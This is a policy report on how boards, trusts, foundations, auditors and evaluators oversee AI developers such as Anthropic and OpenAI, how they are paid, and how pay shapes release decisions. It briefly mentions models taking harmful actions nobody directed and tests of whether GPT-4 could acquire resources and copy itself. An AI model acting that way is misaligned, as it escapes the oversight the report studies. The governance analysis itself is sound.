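# Incentive design for board members and external overseers of AI developers

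## Who oversees an AI developer and what they can decide

AI developers are companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. Their executives decide what to build and when to release it, under pressure from investors, customers and rivals to move quickly. Overseers are the people and organizations outside management whose task is to check those executives. They include the directors on the company's board and, at some developers, a charity or trust that chooses those directors. They also include outside firms and institutes that test the models or certify that the company follows a standard.

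Delaying a release can harm the overseer responsible. A director with shares loses money if the delay lowers the share price, an evaluator may lose the next contract, and a director who angers the people who elected her may lose her seat. Companies and legislators can change these incentives by paying overseers differently, making them harder to dismiss, or holding them liable for what they allow. Banks, company auditors and pollution inspectors have worked with such arrangements for much longer than AI developers, which have only a few years of experience with them. Incentives can only improve decisions that overseers have the power to make, so this report covers those powers first.

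### Directors and their duties

Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law gives a company's board the power to direct its business. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them or overrule them on whether to release a model. Boards usually include both executives and independent directors, who are not employees and have no disqualifying tie to the company, such as a large supply contract. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has seven board seats. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, hold two of them. The lead independent director is Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

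Every director owes the company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care concerns how she decides, so she must inform herself, question management and think before she votes. Delaware courts apply a lenient test, asking only whether she was grossly negligent, and otherwise leave business judgements alone. A director who reads the test results for a new model, asks about the failures and then votes for release has met this duty even if the model later causes damage.

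Under the duty of loyalty, a board member must act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, and she may not use her seat to enrich herself at their expense. She would breach this duty if she secretly owned part of a rival developer and voted to hold back the company's model to help that rival.

Neither duty makes safety a goal in its own right. A director of an ordinary company can defend a delay by arguing that an accident would cost the shareholders more than the delay. Her defense is weaker if an accident would cost them less because the damage would fall on strangers who can't recover their losses from the company.

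Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted a legal form that loosens this, the public benefit corporation. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial returns, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, states its purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

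The form lets directors delay a profitable release, but it doesn't oblige them to. They decide for themselves how much weight to give each interest. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic has warned investors it may delay or abandon opportunities even where this hurts the share price in the near term. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when public benefit gets expensive, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*.

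Under Delaware law, a director meets her duties in these balancing decisions if she was informed, had no conflict of interest, and reached a result that some person of ordinary sound judgement could approve. Since 2020, owning the company's shares has not by itself counted as a conflict in these decisions. A director with several million dollars in shares can therefore be legally disinterested while losing money on every month of delay. In ordinary use, "disinterested" means having nothing to gain or lose financially from the decision. Anthropic has adopted something close to this much stricter standard for one group of overseers, but not for its directors.

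### Anthropic

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up in 2023, oversee the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees and arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a single special share, called Class T, which pays no dividend and which the trustees can't sell. Its main use is to elect and remove directors. Under the terms in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees could at first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three.

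Four of the five trustee seats were filled in late October 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of the four made a career in AI safety research, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

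Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to the company's public description as reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) that selecting five people to oversee such consequential decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

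Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, interprets the filing as giving the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic summarizes their role as choosing directors and advising the board and executives. Before the IPO, the trustees also had a right to advance notice of some events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and loops sees this notice as a chance for them to act through their directors.

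Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026. The flotation left the trust in place and also gave power to Founder LLC, a private company owned by the seven co-founders. Founder LLC holds one Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director whom the trust does not elect. Members of the public can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each but together never carry more than 49.9%. Amazon, Google and other business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have no votes unless the law requires them. These terms come from the preliminary filing of October, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports the same powers for the founders and the trust in the revised prospectus.

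Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and any four of the seven can decide how to cast its 50.1% of the votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority forms, the LLC's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes, according to Lichtenberg. The arrangement ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so outsiders would need more than one annual election to replace most of the directors.

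The founders' share of the votes is much larger than their share of the company's value. Together they hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, based on adding up the figures that Financial Express took from the prospectus. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares into its own charitable fund, which Lichtenberg puts at about 5% of the company, so the founders' stake is roughly a tenth. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they do, their remaining shares will make up about 2% of the company's value but carry a majority of its general votes.

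If the executives want to release a model that the trustees consider dangerous, the trustees can argue with the board, and they can remove and replace the directors they elected. They can't forbid the release or dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves. Blocking the release or replacing him would take four of the board's seven votes.

Anthropic's trust may have less control over a fourth board seat than most coverage suggests. Stokel-Walker reports that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. HeadTopics, a news aggregator and so a source to treat with some caution, gives a more detailed account in which the trust elects three directors outright and the other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.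 The two accounts are compatible if the seventh director formally counts as one of the trust's four but is subject to this consent requirement. Anthropic says the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the majority, which leaves room for such a requirement.

Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on the committee that can refuse the trust's seventh director. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts any company that a single holder controls. The Standard reports that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the trust controls most of the board. The trust's own power therefore allows Amodei to sit on the committee.

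An empty seventh seat would leave the board with three directors elected by the trust and three others. Under the certificate of incorporation that loops examined in early October 2026, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Anthropic had such a vacancy at the time, because Jay Kreps, a director whom the trust had elected, had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. The trust's three remaining directors could not outvote the other three by themselves on any matter where Amodei was free to vote. If the tie-break survived the flotation, a refusal by the nominating committee would have the same effect.

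On Mowshowitz's reading, founders and employees of the listed company can also overrule the trust by voting together. The company has a new class of shares, Class E, for employees other than the co-founders. These shares have no economic value and carry votes only on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. Before the flotation, the certificate gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent and large majorities of several other classes, though loops suspected that the trust's unpublished founding agreement contained some way to dissolve it.

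The employees' votes could therefore be decisive in a serious dispute. Neither the founders nor the employees can override the trust alone. The trust's safety depends on the majorities required for an override, and on how employees would vote if the trustees had just blocked a release on which the value of the employees' shares depended. Without the trust, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions in the charter, but someone other than the trustees would choose the directors who weigh public benefit against other interests.

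### OpenAI

At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a charity has the role that the trust has at Anthropic. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that the company began under a non-profit board whose directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. That board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned within days. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.

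California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, agreed to a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI as part of that change. Under the memorandum, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Stokel-Walker describes no founders' share or separate nominating committee that would limit this power, so on paper the foundation has firmer control of the board than the trust has at Anthropic. The memorandum also covers the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to safety procedures and can halt the release of a model even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

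The published accounts of Anthropic's rules describe no comparable power. Anthropic's board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A board committee ordinarily has whatever authority the board delegates to it.

The weak point in OpenAI's oversight is that many of the foundation's directors also serve on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of charity law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that with such an overlap it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has partly addressed this concern. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, whom the foundation appointed in September 2026, attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

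Even with separate seats, a director of OpenAI's foundation who owns no shares has a reason to care about the share price. The foundation owns 26% of the company, so the money it has for charitable work rises and falls with OpenAI's value. This motive may be harder to resist because it is respectable. Anthropic's trust has no such holding.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written procedure for dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The board's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release.

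At Anthropic, too, executives and staff decide how to build and deploy Claude, under the board's supervision. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus to leave such a decision to the board. So at both companies, a model is released unless an overseer objects. An overseer who objects must openly oppose a chief executive who has already made up his mind, while staying quiet will go unnoticed. Overseers will therefore tend to stay quiet if their incentives merely keep them comfortable.

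### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Other large developers have no trust or charity above the board, and their founders control the votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a joint majority at Alphabet, Google's parent, through the same kind of shares. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, concentrated power in Elon Musk when it listed in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Independent directors at these companies have a board's ordinary legal powers, but they keep their seats only while the controlling founder wants them. Outside shareholders have even less influence. Activists raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings for years, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion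 to settle concerns about the same subject.

### Auditors and evaluators

External auditors and evaluators have no votes in the company. An auditor certifies whether a developer meets a stated rule or its own commitments. In January 2025, for example, the firm Schellman certified that Anthropic met ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. This kind of auditor examines procedures, and a company can follow excellent procedures and still build a dangerous model.

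An external evaluator tests an AI developer's models or safeguards. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 to see whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. The testers reported their findings, and OpenAI made the release decision. Anthropic has since agreed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company.

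An auditor's strongest sanction is to refuse the certificate. An evaluator can send an alarming report to the board, or publish it if the contract allows. Auditors and evaluators can change a decision only by persuading someone with the power to make it. The developer typically chooses both and can decline to invite them back.

| Overseer | What it can block | Who appoints it | Who can remove it |
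|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's board | Any company decision, including a release, by majority vote | The trust elects a majority, with a reported condition on the seventh seat; the founders' 50.1% normally decides the rest | The trust, for the directors it elects (with the same condition); shareholders, for the rest |
| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Whatever the board authorises it to block | The board | The board |
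| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nothing directly; it acts by replacing directors | Existing trustees elect new ones | Trustees can decline to re-elect a colleague; founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| OpenAI's commercial board | Any company decision, by majority vote | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Foundation |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing by a direct vote on the company's business, apart from its safety committee's power; it can replace every company director | Its own board fills its seats | Its own board, seat by seat |
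| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The release of a model, even one that meets the company's thresholds | The foundation's board | The foundation's board |
| Boards of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX | Any company decision, by majority vote | Shareholders, with founders in control of the vote | The same shareholders |
| External auditor | Its own certificate | Usually the developer | Usually the developer, by ending the contract |
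| External evaluator | Nothing; it can report and sometimes publish | Usually the developer | Usually the developer, by ending access |

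## What AI developers pay their overseers

Anthropic pays its trustees entirely in cash and will pay its outside directors mostly in shares. Both sets of terms come from the preliminary prospectus of October 2026, as reported by Financial Express (2026), and could change in the final version.

### Anthropic's trustees

Each of Anthropic's trustees receives $400,000 a year, and Neil "Buddy" Shah receives another $25,000 for chairing the trust. The trust's rules forbid trustees to buy or hold Anthropic shares. Their pay can't depend on the company's profits or actions, so a trustee earns the same whether Anthropic releases a model now or delays it for six months. Anthropic likewise says, in its announcement of Ben Bernanke's appointment, that trustees own no equity and receive pay only for their time and service.

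The rule about company actions also limits rewards for caution. Anthropic couldn't pay trustees a bonus for every release it delayed. It probably couldn't tie their fees to its accident record either, because that record depends largely on the company's actions.

The reported ban covers Anthropic's own shares, and Financial Express doesn't mention funds that hold them. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that investors expect Anthropic to join the Nasdaq 100 quickly. A trustee whose pension follows that index would then own a small part of the company, though rarely enough to sway a decision.

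Shah has a larger indirect connection. Financial Express reports that he will be one of the first managers of the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. If this is the charitable fund that received 846.8 million Anthropic shares, its holding was worth about $70 billion at the flotation price of $83. Shah would own none of it, but he would help manage a charity whose budget, like the OpenAI Foundation's, rises and falls with the share price.

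Besides Shah's fee, Anthropic paid the trust $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2026. Four trustees at the reported rates would cost about $1.2 million over nine months, so at least $7 million was for something else. That money could pay for lawyers and technical advisers, who would let the trustees question a release without relying on the executives' account of it. But it comes from the company the trustees oversee. If executives can cut it, they can weaken the trust without reducing anyone's salary.

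### Anthropic's directors

Anthropic had no formal policy for paying non-employee directors until September 2026. Under that policy, each receives $100,000 a year in cash and, from the 2027 annual meeting, $325,000 a year in shares. A director who chairs a committee receives another $30,000 in cash. The basic package totals $425,000, the same amount Shah earns as chair of the trust, but about three quarters of it is in shares.

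The $325,000 is the value of the shares when Anthropic awards them, and the director would gain or lose as the price moved afterwards. At $83 each, it would buy about 3,900 shares. Investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 a share in March 2025, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026). An award of $325,000 at that price would have been worth about $4.8 million at the flotation.

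The table sets out the terms for Anthropic's overseers, as Financial Express reports them.

| Overseer | Cash per year | Shares per year | Vesting | Rule on holding or selling | Link to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | $400,000 | None | Does not apply | May not buy or hold Anthropic shares | None; the rule on company actions probably forbids one |
| Chair of the trust | $425,000 | None | Does not apply | Same ban | Same |
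| Non-employee director | $100,000 | $325,000 from 2027 | Not reported | Not reported | None reported |
| Non-employee director who chairs a committee | $130,000 | $325,000 from 2027 | Not reported | Not reported | None reported |

The unreported terms of directors' share awards could matter as much as the amounts. If directors who leave forfeit their unvested shares (those not yet theirs to keep), a director who expects to be removed for blocking a release also expects to lose money. Rules on selling would determine whether she can sell her shares before anyone knows if a model she approved was safe.

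### What the directors already own

Vas Narasimhan of Novartis holds far more Anthropic stock than the new policy would give him. He joined the board in April 2026 as a nominee of the trust, and he chairs the board's compensation committee. Financial Express puts his holding at 176,050 shares, worth about $14.6 million at the flotation price. At that price, he would need 45 years of the new annual awards to accumulate that many shares.

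Nearly all of these shares are an investment rather than pay. Bodhi LLC, a company that Narasimhan owns with his wife, paid $9,999,614 for preferred shares equivalent to 169,770 shares after September's ten-for-one split. That is $58.90 each, the price Protos gives for the May 2026 funding round, so he appears to have invested soon after the trust put him on the board. By the flotation, the investment had gained about $4.1 million.

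Narasimhan's other 6,280 shares come from restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares once certain conditions are met, usually a period of service. Reed Hastings has 9,410 shares through such units, according to Financial Express. At $83 a share, Narasimhan's units were worth about $520,000 and Hastings' about $780,000. Both men held their units before the first awards under the new policy, so Anthropic must have granted them separately.

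Either director may have more units that vest later. American ownership tables of this kind omit those units because they count only the shares a person already owns or can obtain within 60 days.

Hastings is a billionaire, so $780,000 is unlikely to influence him. A much larger sum may be at stake for the donor-advised fund he set up, which expressed a non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of Anthropic shares in the flotation. Donors to this type of charitable account give up ownership of the money but recommend which charities receive it. Financial Express also mentions a proposed $3 million purchase involving Chris Liddell, who sits with Narasimhan on the safety and risk committee.

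### Disinterested trustees, directors with shares

The trustees are financially disinterested, but that does not make the directors they elect disinterested. The trust nominated Narasimhan, and Anthropic says the trust also appointed Hastings. Even if the trustees elected someone with no stake in the company, the pay policy would give her $325,000 in shares every year. If the share price held steady and she neither sold shares nor declined awards, she would have $975,000 in Anthropic stock after three annual awards.

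Suppose delaying a model lowered the share price by 1% from its flotation level. A trustee who followed the rules would lose nothing on shares of her own. Hastings would lose about $7,800 on his reported units, and Narasimhan about $146,000, more than the $130,000 in cash he would earn in a year as a director and committee chair. Dario Amodei, who kept about 237 million shares after the flotation, would lose roughly $197 million.

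The directors who would vote on the delay therefore have money at stake. Such stakes may or may not change directors' decisions, and $146,000 may be too little for someone as well paid as the head of Novartis to notice.

### OpenAI and the listed developers

Some OpenAI directors sit on the boards of both the foundation and the company, so their pay could come from either or both. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined both in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). If the company pays these directors in shares, they have a personal stake in the business that the foundation is supposed to control. A cash fee from the foundation alone would not create that stake.

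American charities must list each director's pay in an annual tax return. The foundation's return for 2026, its first full year under the new structure, is not due until 2027. The commercial company is unlisted, so it doesn't have to publish an annual account of directors' pay for shareholders. If it goes public, its prospectus will have to describe directors' pay and shareholdings, as Anthropic's did.

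Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft already report each outside director's pay in the proxy statement sent to shareholders before each annual meeting. SpaceX came under the same disclosure rules when it went public. No trust with financially disinterested members oversees these boards, so the directors' pay and holdings matter even more.

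## Whether pay should favour safety, growth or neither

Anthropic pays its outside directors mostly in shares, so they gain when its shareholders gain. Its trustees receive a fixed fee and gain from neither a release nor a delay. Another option is to reward overseers for caution. The choice depends mostly on how much harm a bad release would do to people outside the company and on whether pay influences overseers' decisions.

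### Who holds each position

Companies usually justify paying directors in shares on the grounds that directors make decisions with other people's money. A director who owns shares loses some of her own money when she wastes theirs. Supporters of share pay can also point to overseers who answered to nobody and did badly. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) study "guardians", people who choose their own successors and may sacrifice investors' profits to a social mission. They argue that a company can measure profit and pay people for raising it, but that benefit to society is too open-ended to reward in the same way. They conclude that guardians may do too much or too little. They point to rules that let a large majority of shareholders remove guardians, and don't propose giving guardians shares.

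Anthropic pays its trustees in a way that favours neither safety nor growth, and presents their lack of shares as part of their independence from management and investors. Judges receive fixed salaries for much the same reason.

Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reports the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita's view that directors' independence is not enough, and that an AI developer also needs something to encourage them to pursue its social goal. He suggests outside scrutiny of the board's decisions and perhaps incentives designed around that goal.

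When Anthropic set up its trust, it wrote that the legal form of a public benefit corporation doesn't align directors' incentives with the public's interests, and it offered the trust as a remedy. Its directors' pay now works against that remedy, because they hold shares and gain whenever neglecting the public raises the share price.

### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a company is worth V and its board must decide whether to release a new model. With probability p, the release causes a disaster that destroys the company and does harm worth 10V to people outside it. Otherwise, it adds 10% to the company's value. If the board decides against the release, nothing changes.

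A director with shares worth S gains 0.1S if the release goes well and loses S in a disaster. Her expected gain is

(1 − p) × 0.1S − p × S = 0.1S − 1.1pS

This is positive whenever p, the chance of disaster, is below 0.1/1.1, or 9.1%. The limit does not depend on S, so below it a director with $10,000 in shares and a founder with $10 billion would both profit on average from release, though the founder has a stronger incentive.

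Now count the people outside the company. A disaster costs everyone together 11V, so release is worthwhile only when

(1 − p) × 0.1V > p × 11V

This holds when p is below 0.1/11.1, or 0.9%. When p is between 0.9% and 9.1%, the director can expect to profit from releases that leave everyone together worse off.

That calculation leaves out the benefits to customers and others who get more from the model than they pay for it. If those benefits equal the company's gain, a successful release is worth 0.2V and the limit rises to 0.2/11.2, or 1.8%. Even with those benefits included, a release with a 5% chance of disaster has an expected net cost of about $540 billion if the company is worth $1.5 trillion. A director holding one year's award of $325,000 in shares would expect to gain about $14,600 by approving it.

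Fixed pay sets no limit on risk, since a trustee earns the same $400,000 a year whether the chance of disaster is 0.1% or 50%. In practice, she has a slight financial reason to refuse every release, because her fee would probably stop if a disaster destroyed the company and wouldn't rise if the release succeeded. But a 1% chance of losing a year's fee is an expected loss of only $4,000.

A company can use a bonus for caution to produce any limit it wants, but the amount is easy to get wrong. Suppose the director with $325,000 in shares also receives a payment whenever she blocks a release. A payment of about $26,100 would make her stop at the 1.8% limit. But if the release would have added only 8% to the share price, the same payment would make her better off refusing even a perfectly safe model. A trustee without shares would earn more by refusing every release, however small the bonus.

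The limits come from one formula. Write g for the company's gain, b for the outside benefits and h for the outside harm, each as a multiple of V. Counting everyone, release is worthwhile when p is below

(g + b) / (1 + g + b + h)

The 1 stands for the loss of the whole company. The table varies the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Limit for an overseer with shares | Limit counting everyone |
|---|---|---|
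| Gain 0.1V, no outside benefits, outside harm 10V | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| Same, with outside benefits of 0.1V | 9.1% | 1.8% |
| Gain 0.1V, outside benefits 0.1V, outside harm 100V | 9.1% | 0.2% |
| Gain 0.1V, outside benefits 0.1V, outside harm V | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Gain 0.1V, outside benefits V, outside harm 10V | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Gain 0.01V, outside benefits 0.01V, outside harm 10V | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Gain 0.1V, outside benefits 0.1V, outside harm 10V, but the company loses only 30% of its value | 25% | 1.9% |

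Paying an overseer in shares can therefore lead her to set the right limit on risk. This happens when the ratio of outsiders' losses to the company's loss equals the ratio of outsiders' benefits to the company's gain. If the first ratio is higher, she will be too permissive, and if it is lower, she will be too cautious. The gap between shareholders' and outsiders' losses is widest when the company would survive the disaster, because shareholders then lose less while outsiders suffer just as much.

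Boards more often choose between releasing a model now and releasing it after more testing. Suppose the delay costs the company 1% of V. An overseer with shares gains from waiting if the testing lowers the chance of disaster by more than about 0.9 percentage points. If harm to outsiders is also counted, a drop of 0.09 points is enough to justify waiting, or 0.18 points if the delay costs customers as much as it costs the company.

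### How much harm falls on outsiders

The case for favoring safety depends on outside harm being large. The Standard compares Anthropic's expected value of $1.5 trillion with the company's warning that AI could kill up to 8 billion people. The worked example assumes much less harm. Its outside harm of 10V is $15 trillion at that valuation, which is equivalent to 1.5 million deaths if each death counts as a loss of $10 million, close to the figures American regulators use.

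No AI accident has come close to this, so the premise rests on forecasts. Still, the first of the 88 risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models have already behaved in unintended ways and may do so again, including by taking harmful actions that nobody directed, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

Shareholders can disregard much of the harm their company might cause because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this limit among the reasons companies take too little care, with competition, overconfidence and the hope of a government rescue. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has a professional interest in the problem, although his employer did not fund the research.

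Trout also argues that markets do more to prevent accidents that hurt a product's buyers than accidents that hurt other people. Customers leave a company whose product harms them, and the share price falls. Owning shares may therefore make a director much more careful about a model that deletes customers' files than about one that helps someone make a biological weapon.

Delay also harms people, such as patients who wait longer for a treatment that a better model would have helped to find. Mint reports that Anthropic cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI's cumulative economic impact worldwide will reach $22.5 trillion through 2031, and suggests that even this is probably too low. If the benefits to people outside the company were ten times its own gain, the limit counting everyone would rise to 9.1%, and paying in shares would produce that limit.

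For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that would take $1.5 trillion of outside benefits from one release, or a fifteenth of IDC's total for all AI. This seems too much to expect from a single model when customers can keep using the previous one. Delaying the release by a few months would also lose only part of the benefit. The objection is much stronger for a model that could do only moderate harm. If outside harm is no larger than V, benefits equal to the company's own gain are enough to make shares the right incentive. Favoring safety therefore makes most sense for decisions about the most dangerous models and much less for ordinary products.

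### Staff and suppliers with shares

Even a neutral overseer works among people who gain from release. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way market pressure makes companies abandon their social aims. In their account, a bidder offers to buy a clean company and make it more profitable by letting it pollute. A shareholder may dislike the pollution, but her few votes won't decide the sale, so she takes the money. Directors who fear losing control to such a bidder allow the pollution themselves.

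*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies this idea to AI developers but finds that the pressure comes from employees and computing suppliers rather than ordinary investors. OpenAI and Anthropic restricted the power of ordinary investors while giving shares to employees and to the technology companies that supply their computing power. These groups want growth as much as any investor does. Employees can also cripple the company by leaving, and suppliers can do so by switching off its servers. Staff paid only a salary would tend to prefer a steadier course, since they could lose their jobs if a gamble failed and would earn little from one that succeeded.

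OpenAI's board met this pressure when it dismissed Sam Altman. About 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, as Fried and Reiter recount. Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and the supplier of its servers, promised them jobs. Outside investors were also pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering valuing the company's equity at zero. The board gave way, and three months later, in February 2024, employees could sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

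The *Harvard Law Review* chapter calls its account of these events speculative. Many employees may have been loyal to Altman or thought that the board had treated him badly. The threat would have been credible either way, because they could easily find other work.

Staff have more at stake now. OpenAI's stock pay averages about $1.5 million per employee, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. Across roughly 4,000 employees, that is about $6 billion. The average is about 34 times that of 18 large technology companies in the year before they went public.

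*Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that Anthropic's outstanding stock options and stock units were worth $232.5 billion at the flotation price, or nearly $44 million for each of its 5,300 employees. The average is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds, because those who joined early have far more than recent recruits. The research firm Sacra estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees could have at least $1 million in vested equity. If a delay lowered the share price by 1%, holders of the options and stock units would together lose about $2.3 billion on paper.

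The loss would matter most just before employees could sell their shares. VCCircle's *Anthropic's record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and can sell up to another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. A director who blocks a major release shortly before then may lower the price at which thousands of her colleagues can sell.

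Anthropic could reduce this pressure by paying staff more in cash. Young companies pay in shares partly because they have little cash, but Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. By comparison, the company had $26.8 billion of stock pay not yet recorded as an expense in mid-2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026). But it has committed about $800 billion to computing, and researchers who want a share of future growth could get one from a rival.

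Staff equity strengthens the case against giving overseers shares. If executives and staff propose every release with less than a 9.1% chance of disaster, overseers with the same incentive will approve them all. But the OpenAI episode shows that overseers' pay can achieve little alone. The directors who dismissed Altman were already willing to put the company's value at risk. They lost because the employees could leave, and paying directors a bonus for caution would not have kept the employees.

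### Whether pay changes judgement

A director who owns shares can still vote against her own financial interest. The argument that equity makes people favour riskier choices rests largely on reasoning about who gains and who loses from those choices, and the studies of directors' shareholdings are about other industries.

Pay probably has most influence when the facts are unclear. Nobody can measure whether a model has a 0.5% or a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and a director may hear sensible people argue for each figure. If believing the higher figure would cost her money, she may find the lower one more convincing without being corrupt. In the example, this could decide her vote even if she sincerely meant to apply the 1.8% limit.

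A bonus for caution would bias an overseer towards excessive caution, and it might also weaken the motives that made her good at the job. Someone who became a trustee because she worries about AI could start to see refusal as something she does for money. Her colleagues might also take her less seriously, because executives could put her warning that a model is dangerous down to greed if it earned her a bonus, whereas they would have to answer her reasons if she were on a fixed fee. We can only guess how strong these effects would be among AI overseers, but the loss of credibility would hurt trustees and evaluators, who depend on persuading others.

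Someone would also have to decide when an overseer had earned the bonus. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* discusses a similar plan for staff, who would receive more shares if the company met its safety goals and avoided accidents. Safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it has a great deal of influence over pay, and the chapter suggests an outside referee such as Anthropic's trust. This works only if the trustees have nothing to gain from the result. If their pay depended on the same measures, the company would need another referee.

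### Wrong releases and wrong delays

In the worked example, a disaster causes a loss of 11V, at least 55 times the loss from refusing a model that would have been safe, which is at most 0.2V. The loss from a disaster is also permanent, whereas a board can release a delayed model later. The 1.8% limit already takes the full loss from a disaster into account, so this difference is not a reason to reward caution as well. An overseer who applies the limit is being as cautious as the example justifies, and a bonus for caution would make her refuse releases that are worth making.

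An overseer who always refuses does a lot of damage. At a company worth $1.5 trillion, a release with a 0.1% chance of disaster has an expected value of about $283 billion to everyone combined. Blocking it permanently would forfeit that value, which is more than half of what approving the release with a 5% chance of disaster would cost.

A refusal can also bring about what the overseer wanted to prevent. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. For two decades they settled their disagreements with Unilever in private. In July 2021 they announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts, lawsuits and sales of Unilever securities by several American states followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave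 the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the territories Israel controls.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the failed dismissal of Altman eventually led some of the most safety-minded researchers to leave and start competing companies. They argue that this may have made OpenAI less safe.

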